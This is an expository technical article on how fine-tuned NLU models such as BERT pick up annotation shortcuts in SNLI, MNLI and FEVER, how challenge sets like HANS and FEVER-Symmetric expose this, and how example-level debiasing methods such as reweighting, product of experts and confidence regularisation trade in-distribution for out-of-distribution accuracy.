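# Feature-level debiasing of natural language understanding models

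## How language understanding models come to rely on dataset shortcuts

Natural language understanding (NLU) models label text according to its meaning, for example by judging whether a review is favourable, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a source backs a claim. Since the late 2010s, researchers have usually built these models by taking a neural network such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of English from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning it on labelled examples of the task, often several hundred thousand of them. The fine-tuned models tend to score well on held-out examples from the same dataset but can do badly on other data. In many documented cases, the network has learned surface cues, such as an association between the word "nobody" and one particular label.

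Such a cue is a shortcut feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in a dataset but not in general. Feature-level debiasing aims to reduce the shortcut information in the network's internal representation of a text. That information comes mostly from how people wrote the datasets.

### Two tasks and three training sets

Most of this research uses two tasks, one of which is natural language inference (NLI). The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Entailment is looser here than in logic, requiring only that a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."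 This entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, because it may or may not be true.

Fact verification has the same structure, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. The evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information to decide. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example labelled "refutes", in which the claim is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" and the evidence is "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons."

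Studies throughout the literature often train models on the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), its multi-genre successor (MNLI), and FEVER (Fact Extraction and Verification). *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports around 570,000 pairs in SNLI and around 430,000 in MNLI.

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Source of the premise or evidence | What annotators wrote |
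|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | about 570,000 pairs | entailment, neutral, contradiction | Flickr image captions | three hypotheses per premise, one for each label |
| MNLI | about 430,000 pairs | the same three | several genres, among them fiction, letters, telephone speech and a 9/11 report | the same |
| FEVER | 185,445 claims | supported, refuted, not enough information | opening sections of Wikipedia pages | claims based on a Wikipedia sentence, and altered versions of them |

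In all three datasets, people wrote one of the two texts following instructions. The crowd workers behind SNLI and MNLI saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators turned a Wikipedia sentence into claims about a single fact, then changed the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, substituting a similar entity or relation, substituting a dissimilar one, making them more general and making them more specific. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from, and picked out the evidence. The full FEVER task also requires a system to find that evidence in Wikipedia, but debiasing studies give the model the claim and the evidence together, which makes FEVER a sentence-pair problem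 like NLI.

In trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". They gave the annotators more examples and changed the annotation interface to highlight mutations containing the word, but negation still became the best-known shortcut in the dataset.

### How annotation leaves artefacts

A dataset artefact is a regularity in the labels that comes from how the data were collected or annotated. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers who must write many hypotheses in a short time develop habits that differ by label. To test for this, they trained an off-the-shelf classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses without the premises. FastText treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. On MNLI, it reached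 53.9% on the test set "matched" to the genres of the training data and 52.3% on the "mismatched" one, compared with about 35% for guessing the most frequent label.

They then asked which words carry the signal, and ranked words by pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word}, \cdot)\, p(\cdot, \text{class})}$$

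"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" ranks words by their pointwise mutual information with each label. This value is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts, and grows as they occur together more often. The paper adds 100 to every raw count, which pushes rare words down the ranking. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicated contradiction. Entailed hypotheses often used generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" in place of the premise's dog, guitar or beach. Neutral hypotheses often had modifiers, superlatives and clauses of purpose or cause, which are easy ways to add something plausible that the premise does not settle. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs behind SNLI show dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions given to annotators. The SNLI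 guidelines had one worked example, about two dogs in a field. Its sample entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors", and its sample neutral hypothesis had a purpose clause.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same thing with a neural sentence encoder, which reached 69.0% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. They used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label, $p(l \mid w)$. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always under contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them under contradiction. When a photograph shows people doing something, the quickest way to write a false sentence about it is to say that they are sleeping.

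Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. The hypothesis-only model beat the majority guess on six, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written the hypotheses from scratch. It did no better than the majority guess on the other four. On one of the six, a dataset about the roles that participants play in events, the model reached 86.6% against a majority share of 65.4%. Some of its correct answers required only background knowledge and no premise, such as that "Mr. Falls was sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Accuracy on the hypothesis alone therefore reflects both artefacts and ordinary background knowledge.

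Schuster and colleagues tried to separate the effect of world knowledge from that of dataset shortcuts in FEVER. They trained BERT on claims without evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy on a development set split evenly among three labels. Then they trained a simpler claim-only network twice, once starting from word vectors that encode a good deal of world knowledge and once starting from random vectors. Accuracy was 57.3% with the first set of vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so the knowledge in the word vectors accounts for only about three of the 24 points by which the network beat the majority guess. The network could have learned facts from the training claims instead, but Thorne and colleagues had kept each Wikipedia source page within a single split, so facts about the subject of a training claim should help little with the development claims.

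The rest comes largely from phrasing. To find the phrases, Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information, which weights the association between a phrase $w$ and a label $l$ by how often the two occur together:

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l) \cdot \log\left(\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}\right)$$

Nearly all the phrases most strongly associated with the "refutes" label were negations. Refuted claims make up only about a fifth of the training set, but they contained 83% of its occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to". The pattern was somewhat stronger in the development set, so learning it raises a model's score in ordinary evaluation. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) later repeated the test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The model reached 61.50% accuracy from the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence, and the paper attributes the claim-only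 result to the synthetic way the claims were created.

Word overlap differs from these cues because detecting it requires comparing the two texts. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Again, the likely cause is that annotators saved effort, here by deleting words from the premise, which usually leaves a sentence that still follows from it. Entailed hypotheses are also shorter. About 60% have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine.

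A short list of words cannot fully account for these patterns. Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most telling words are not very frequent, and that workers evidently drew on many habits at once. A classifier reaches 67% accuracy by combining many weak cues.

### Why training by average loss takes the cues up

Fine-tuning looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

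$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's probability for each label given input $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the annotated label. The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y_i$. Every example has equal weight, and the formula does not distinguish a correct prediction based on meaning from one based on the word "not".

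Minimizing average training loss puts little pressure on a model to look beyond a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines the pairs in the MNLI training set whose premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The rule "if the words overlap, answer entailment" gives the correct label for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong one for 261. A model that uses only the overlap does best by giving entailment a probability of 2,158/2,419, or 0.89. If the only classes are entailment and non-entailment, its average cross-entropy on these pairs is then about 0.34, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. To remove the remaining 0.34, the model would have to learn the syntax that sets the 261 pairs apart. But the 2,419 pairs are only 0.6% of the 392,702 in the training set, so complete success on them would lower the overall average loss by about 0.002.

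A model can fit about half of the 261 counterexamples without giving up the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the model can learn a second shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction. The imbalance is greater for narrower versions of the overlap rule. Where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, 1,274 pairs support the rule and 72 contradict it, and where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, the counts are 1,004 and 58.

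BERT's errors come mostly from what training on MNLI rewards, and it seems unlikely that the model simply could not represent the relevant syntax. Earlier tests had found that the same pretrained model handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subject from object. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, it failed completely on pairs that differ only in who is subject and who is object. McCoy and colleagues also kept the architecture the same and added 30,000 constructed pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Many of these pairs break the overlap rule. BERT then got practically every new pair of the same kinds right, and its accuracy on MNLI itself did not suffer (84.4% against 84.1%). Part of this improvement surely came from familiarity with the templates, since when they withheld some kinds of pair from the added data, BERT did well on some of these and scored 0%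 on others. Architecture has some influence too. A model that receives each sentence with its parse tree got 11% of one difficult group right, while two models without parse trees got 1% and 3% from the same training data.

A correlation in the data does not prove that a particular model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for correlation and model use separately. They prompted a large language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI without showing it the labels, and kept the patterns that correlated reliably with a label. They then edited each pattern out of a sample of sentence pairs, preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. The patterns they found included overlap and negation, which the first studies had identified eight years earlier. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on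 six. Cues for contradiction that changed BERT's predictions had no such effect on RoBERTa's, though both models had learned from the same data.

### Task features, shortcut features and the parts of a model

Most debiasing papers share a simple view of the problem, which *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly. The paper assumes that the features of an input $x$ can be divided into task features $x^t$, whose relation to the label $y$ stays the same across datasets, and shortcut features $x^b$, whose relation to the label changes. In the Magic Johnson example, the task feature is the conflict between what the claim denies and what the evidence reports, which would refute the claim in any dataset. The shortcut feature is the phrase "did not", which signals "refutes" only because of how FEVER's annotators worked. A model trained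 on such a dataset can predict the label from either feature. On this view, debiasing aims to model $P(Y \mid X^t)$, the probability of the label given the task features alone.

The division between shortcuts and legitimate evidence is an assumption about the world that statistics from a single dataset cannot confirm. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, define a spurious correlation as any attribute $a$ for which $P(Y = y \mid A = a)$ differs from $P(Y = y)$ in the training data, but legitimate evidence also meets this definition. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires either knowledge of how people wrote the data or a second dataset where the correlation breaks. Researchers disagree about whether every correlation between a single feature and a label should be called "spurious".

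Where in the network a shortcut has its effect matters for what one can do about it. Mendelson and Belinkov split a classifier into two stages:

$$f_\theta(x) = \mathcal{F}_{\theta_2}\big(\mathcal{R}_{\theta_1}(x)\big)$$

The first stage, $\mathcal{R}$, maps the input to a vector $z$, called the representation. In BERT, this is usually the output for a special marker at the start of the input. It contains several hundred numbers and draws on both texts. The second stage, $\mathcal{F}$, is the classification head, which turns the representation into label probabilities. For three labels, it typically computes $\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Uz + c)$, where $U$ has one row of weights per label and $c$ has one constant per label. The softmax function rescales the three resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A shortcut therefore affects the prediction when the representation encodes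 it and the head gives weight to the directions that encode it.

Many methods also need an estimate of what the shortcuts alone would predict, which they get from a bias-only model, a deliberately weak or partially blinded classifier. The simplest way to build one is to withhold part of the input, as Gururangan and colleagues did for diagnosis. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses the modern form, in which a pretrained transformer encodes only the hypothesis, $z = g(h)$, and a softmax head trained with cross-entropy loss predicts the label. For FEVER, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a model that sees only the claim. Word overlap depends on both texts, so to model that shortcut researchers often give a small classifier a few hand-picked overlap measurements instead.

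Both approaches require someone to know the shortcut beforehand. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a small network, TinyBERT, in the expectation that it will learn little besides the easy cues. TinyBERT scored 69.4% on FEVER's development set and 43.1% on a test set without the claim cues, compared with 85.6% and 55.1% for full-size BERT. These scores fit the expectation, though a small network also misses things unrelated to shortcuts.

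Results are normally reported as two figures, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out data drawn in the same way as the training set, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data where the training set's regularities no longer hold. A model that relies on shortcuts can have high in-distribution accuracy and low out-of-distribution accuracy. A method that raises out-of-distribution accuracy may lower in-distribution accuracy, because the shortcuts do predict the labels of in-distribution data.

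### How the challenge sets work

To measure out-of-distribution accuracy, researchers build challenge sets, in which a known shortcut gives wrong answers on many of the examples.

The most widely used is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built for models that have learned from MNLI. It targets three rules, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor."
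- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced."
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept."

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns that could plausibly trade places, so that a model would not reject a hypothesis merely because it sounds absurd, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

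One template swaps subject and object, as in the premise "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge." Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so the overlap rule gives entailment. The correct label is non-entailment, because the judge can call the lawyer without the lawyer calling the judge. HANS uses only these two labels because the choice between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in such pairs. Here, the lawyer may have called too, but a reader might take the premise to suggest otherwise. Lyu and colleagues describe the difficult HANS pairs as contradictions, which is stricter than the original labelling. To score a three-label model, McCoy and colleagues take its most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

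BERT scored 0% on the swapped pairs. Across all the pairs that break a rule, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with at least 95% on the pairs that follow one. Half of the HANS pairs are true entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall. Many papers therefore report the non-entailment half separately. People also find the pairs harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they did equally well on both labels, so their errors do not appear to come from the overlap rule. Three linguists averaged 97%.

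FEVER-Symmetric balances the labels for every claim and piece of evidence. For each original claim-evidence pair, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair by hand that has the same label but states a contrary fact, then matched each claim with the other pair's evidence. For example, the original claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers is also paired with new evidence that he played for the Giants and no other team, which supports it. The new claim that he did play for the Lakers is likewise paired with both pieces of evidence. Every claim and piece of evidence therefore appears once under "supports" and once under "refutes", so $p(l \mid w)$ is exactly 0.5 for any phrase in them, and a model that reads only the claim can do no better than chance.

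The first version has 956 pairs, expanded from 239 original ones, and omits the "not enough information" label. Two people relabelled 285 pairs and agreed with the dataset's labels in 94% of cases. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims of the development set to 58.3% on the newly written pairs, where the other two models that Schuster and colleagues tested also scored below 60%. Later work, including that of Lyu and colleagues, also reports results on a second version, which was likewise built by hand to reduce the cues in the claims.

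Models trained on SNLI are usually tested on the Scramble Test (Dasgupta et al., 2018), which has a short and a long subset and reorders words so that overlap becomes misleading. McCoy and colleagues used short and long comparison sentences from the same source. In one pair, the premise is that a certain cat is not nastier than a certain dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. Both sentences contain the same words, but the first does not entail the second, since the dog may be nastier than the cat. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI correctly labelled 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones.

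Gururangan and colleagues built "hard" subsets of the SNLI and MNLI test sets from the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier mislabelled, so that classifier scores zero on them. The strongest of the three full models they tested reached 93.4% on the remaining, "easy" part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. For MNLI, Mendelson and Belinkov use a hard subset of the development data, which other researchers made in the same way. Unlike HANS, these sets keep the style and topics of the original data, but the selection can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed examples, and so becomes a cue for those.

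### Three places to intervene

Debiasing methods can act on the training examples, the representation, or the classification head. Example-level debiasing changes how much each training example counts, or what target the model should match on it, according to how well shortcuts alone predict its label. Schuster and colleagues, for instance, gave extra weight to FEVER claims that contain a give-away phrase but do not have the label that usually goes with it, which lowered the weighted share of "did not" that falls under "refutes" from 83% to 35%. Feature-level debiasing either trains the encoder with an objective that discourages encoding the shortcut or uses concept erasure, which edits the finished representation so that a given class of probe (a small classifier trained on the frozen vectors) can no longer detect the shortcut. The third approach leaves the representation unchanged and refits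 only the classification head, on a sample in which the shortcut and the label are no longer correlated. Ravuru and Srivastava do this with groups defined by the patterns they had confirmed. Better predictions do not by themselves show that the shortcut information has gone, because a refitted head or a network trained on reweighted examples can predict without using a shortcut that remains fully present in the representation.

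## The case for changing how much each training example counts

The word "not" predicts the label "refutes" in FEVER because of how annotators worked, but it also changes what a claim means, so a model that could no longer detect it would misread many claims. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, give this as a reason not to change the representation. They argue that shortcut features in text are often mixed up with useful meaning, and that the problem is how a feature relates to the label in one dataset. Example-level debiasing acts on that relation by making the model learn more from examples it cannot solve with a shortcut.

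The approach is also easy to use. It needs only the label probabilities that any classifier produces, so it works without access to the representation. The extra components run only during training, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower. With BERT trained on MNLI, the standard versions raise accuracy on HANS by roughly four to eight points.

### Where the bias-only model comes from

Most of these methods start from a bias-only model and use the probability it gives to the annotated ("gold") label to estimate how well shortcuts alone would solve an example.

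One way to build such a model is to choose its features by hand. To capture word overlap in MNLI, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) trains a linear classifier on five features, including whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, what share of them do, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* adds a feature for whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree. These features closely match the three rules that HANS targets, so gains on HANS with such a model depend on knowing in advance what the test contains.

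Training a classifier without the premise or the evidence requires less knowledge of particular cues, but such a classifier cannot detect word overlap between the two inputs. He et al. also tried a classifier that sees the words of both sentences but not their order, and it reached 81.2% accuracy on SNLI. They caution that shortcuts do not explain all of this accuracy, since the words of a sentence narrow down what it can mean.

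Using a tiny network removes the need to choose features. The TinyBERT model in *Learning from others' mistakes* has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, and reaches 67% on MNLI. On HANS, it labels 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly and 0.4% of the others, almost the same result as the overlap rule would give. Among 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence, it had answered "contradiction" on 46%, nearly all of which had a negation in the hypothesis. It had answered "entailment" on another 51%, most of which had high word overlap.

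A full-size model can serve the same purpose if it is trained on very little data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first added an artificial shortcut to MNLI by attaching a number to each hypothesis that usually indicated the label. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% where the number indicated the correct label and close to 0% where it didn't. They therefore trained a bias-only BERT on just 2,000 MNLI examples, for three passes, so that it would rely on shortcuts and make confident predictions. Across ten runs with different samples, the models correctly classified 79–85% of the examples that an overlap classifier could solve and 56–59% of the rest. One further run failed to learn anything, though such failures are easy to spot and the training can be rerun.

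In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derive the bias-only model from the main model's own shallow representations instead of using a separate network, and they train the two models together.

### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

Write $p_b(y)$ for the probability that the bias-only model gives to the gold label $y$, and $p_m(y)$ for the main model's probability. The reweighting method that Clark and colleagues use as a baseline multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias-only probability:

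$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reweight}} = -\big(1 - p_b(y)\big)\,\log p_m(y)$$

The overlap pairs in MNLI illustrate why this weight is sensible. Of these pairs, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so a bias-only model that uses only the overlap would give entailment a probability of 0.892. Each entailed pair then has a weight of 0.108 and each of the others 0.892. Both groups therefore have a total weight of about 233, so overlap no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

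Debiased focal loss, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, adds an exponent that controls how steeply the weight falls. In the form that Mendelson and Belinkov give, the loss for one example is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFL}} = -\big(1 - p_b(y)\big)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m(y)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is the reweighting above. The paper's default is $\gamma = 2$. Squaring the weights on the overlap pairs would give the entailments a total weight of 25 and the non-entailments 208, so overlap would now predict non-entailment. A large exponent can therefore overcorrect, at least when the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate.

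In an early form of reweighting, Schuster and colleagues weighted FEVER claims based on their phrases, without using a bias-only model. This raised BERT's accuracy on the newly written FEVER-Symmetric pairs by 3.3 points, to 61.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the supported and refuted claims in the development set by 1.6 points, to 84.6%.

Reweighting uses only the probability that the bias-only model gives the gold label, so it can miss a bias that rules out a wrong label. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding to MNLI hypotheses a token that matched the label only 3% of the time, which almost ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gave the gold label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal. When they randomised the token at test time, ordinary training scored 68.1%, reweighting scored 70.4%, and product of experts, which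 uses the bias-only model's whole distribution over labels, scored 77.3%.

### Product of experts

Product of experts trains the main model as one half of a pair. For each example, it multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_b + \log p_m\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PoE}} = -\log \hat{p}(y)$$

Training then updates the main model to reduce the loss of the combined prediction. Clark et al. train the bias-only model first and freeze it, while *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* trains both models at once but keeps the bias-only loss from altering any layers the two models share. Either way, only the main model makes predictions at test time. He et al. derive the same loss differently, by adding the two models' scores so that the main model fits what the bias-only model leaves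 unexplained.

Suppose the shortcut points to the right answer. The bias-only model gives the gold label a probability of 0.8, the main model gives it 0.4, and each splits the remainder evenly between the other two labels. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.32 for the gold label and 0.03 for each of the others, a total of 0.38, so the combined probability of the gold label is 0.32/0.38, or about 0.84. The loss is 0.17, compared with 0.92 for the main model alone. The gradient on the gold label's logit (its score before the softmax) has a size of one minus the predicted probability, so it shrinks from 0.60 to 0.16, and the main model learns little from this example.

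If the shortcut misleads, the bias-only model might give 0.8 to a wrong label and 0.1 to each of the other two, while the main model predicts as before. The products are then 0.04 for the gold label, 0.24 for the misleading one and 0.03 for the third, so the gold label's combined probability is 0.13. The loss rises from 0.92 to 2.05, the gradient on the gold logit from 0.60 to 0.87, and the gradient that pushes down the misleading label from 0.30 to 0.77. Even if the main model already gave the gold label 0.8, the combined probability would be 0.47, and training would keep pushing the main model to outweigh the shortcut.

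For the same main model, the size of the gradient on the gold logit under each loss is as follows.

| Loss | Shortcut favours the gold label | Shortcut favours a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Product of experts | 0.16 | 0.87 |

If the bias-only model has no preference among the labels, the product equals the main model's own prediction and training proceeds as usual.

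Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic justification. If the shortcut features $x^b$ and the task features $x^t$ are independent of each other once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x^t)\,\frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}$$

When the labels are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant and can be ignored. The bias-only model provides $p(y \mid x^b)$, so to complete the product, the main model must provide $p(y \mid x^t)$. This is the prediction from task features alone, which is the goal of debiasing.

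The independence assumption can fail. In another synthetic test, Clark and colleagues added a second token that revealed whether the planted shortcut was reliable on that example. Where the shortcut was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. Used alone, the main model then assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the shortcut favoured, when an unbiased model would have assigned about 33%. Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the main model scale $\log p_b$ by a factor it computes for each example. This solved the synthetic problem but reached only 64.0% on HANS. In other tasks, the factor tended towards zero, which switches the debiasing off. A penalty to discourage this raised the HANS score to 66.2%, though Clark and colleagues had to choose its strength using the test set.

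### What the methods gain and what they cost

The results below are for BERT trained on MNLI. Each arrow goes from accuracy under ordinary training to accuracy after debiasing.

| Method | Bias-only model | Source | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts | overlap features | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
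| Product of experts | overlap features | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | overlap features | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | *Learning from others' mistakes* | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Product of experts | BERT, 2,000 examples | Utama and colleagues | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |

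Every method improves the HANS score and lowers the MNLI score. The MNLI loss is about one point or less with hand-chosen features and three to four points with the two models that identify shortcuts automatically, probably because those models flag more of the training data. HANS scores vary widely between runs of the same method, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

Overall HANS accuracy obscures opposite changes in the two halves of the dataset. In the TinyBERT experiment, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailed pairs but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed pairs. The model answered "entailment" less often, even on some pairs where that answer was correct.

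Gains on FEVER-Symmetric depend heavily on the implementation. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* reports that product of experts raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%, with no loss on the development set. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), which used its own claim-only model, reports that the same method raised accuracy from 57.9% to 61.7%, with a loss of 2.5 points on the development set.

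He et al. give two reasons why performance drops on in-distribution data: the method no longer optimises for that data, where the shortcut helps, and it shrinks the effective training set. One way to limit the drop is to add back some of the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, doing this with a weight of 0.3 restored MNLI accuracy to 83.3%, but accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs fell from 56.4% to 41.4%. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* instead gradually flattens the bias-only predictions during training, so that the flagged examples regain some of their weight. With product of experts, this annealing recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lost 1.7 on HANS. In a test on paraphrase data, flattening the predictions completely by the end of training returned the model to its original reliance on overlap.

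### Confidence regularisation and soft labels

*Mind the Trade-off* tries to avoid this exchange by keeping every example at full weight and changing the target that the model has to match. It first trains a teacher, an ordinary BERT, on the whole dataset. It then flattens the teacher's predicted distribution $\hat{p}$ according to the bias-only probability of the gold label, $\beta = p_b(y)$:

$$S(\hat{p}, \beta)_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

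Here $K$ is the number of labels. As $\beta$ rises from zero to one, the target moves from the teacher's original prediction toward equal probability for every label. Finally, a fresh BERT learns to reproduce the flattened distributions. This is called self-distillation because the teacher and student have the same architecture.

For example, if a teacher gives the gold label 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, the target for the gold label falls to 0.47 when the bias-only model gives that label 0.8, but only to 0.87 when the bias-only model gives it 0.1. The gold label remains the most probable in both cases, so the student still learns the right answer, but in the first case training penalises any confidence above 0.47. Reweighting and product of experts never push the gold probability down in this way.

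On MNLI, the method kept accuracy at 84.3% while raising the HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1%, about the same as product of experts in the same experiments. FEVER development accuracy rose slightly, from 85.8% to 86.4%. Part of the benefit comes from distillation itself, since a student trained on unflattened predictions reached 64.4% on HANS. The method also made the model's confidence better match its accuracy. It did less well against hypothesis-only cues, scoring 78.3% on the hard subset of the matched MNLI test set, compared with 79.8% for product of experts and 76.8% for ordinary training. It also adds a training stage because, as Mendelson and Belinkov note, the student needs an already trained teacher.

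Confidence regularisation needs enough training examples that the shortcut cannot solve. In Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same, the overlap model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most training targets therefore spread probability almost evenly across the labels. Accuracy on the true duplicates in the development set fell from 88.4% to 85.0%, and accuracy on a challenge set of non-duplicates with high overlap rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts reached 49.9% on that challenge set, but its accuracy on the development duplicates fell further, to 80.8%.

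A later variant, presented in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023), changes the labels and adds a dummy class to the task. When an ordinary teacher model is more than 90% confident on an example, the method moves part of the gold label's probability to the dummy class, by an amount that depends on the teacher's confidence. It ignores the dummy class at test time. Accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric rose from 55.1% to 60.3%, and development accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.5%. On MNLI, HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.1% but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.2%, which is the familiar trade-off. The method treats high confidence as a sign of a shortcut, but a model can also be confident because an example's meaning is clear.

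### What down-weighting discards

A model may still learn something useful from an example it can solve with a shortcut. In the FEVER pair about Magic Johnson, "did not" is enough to suggest "refutes", but the claim also conflicts with the evidence, which is what models are meant to learn to recognise. Because a weight applies to the whole example, reducing it weakens what the model learns from both the wording and the conflict.

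Several experiments suggest that this loss is real. *Mind the Trade-off* found that when product of experts lost accuracy on MNLI, the errors came largely from examples the bias-only model could solve. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the original poor score on HANS. The main model had apparently not learned another way to solve many of those examples. When He et al. took the more drastic step of deleting every training example that the bias-only model labels correctly, in-distribution accuracy fell much further.

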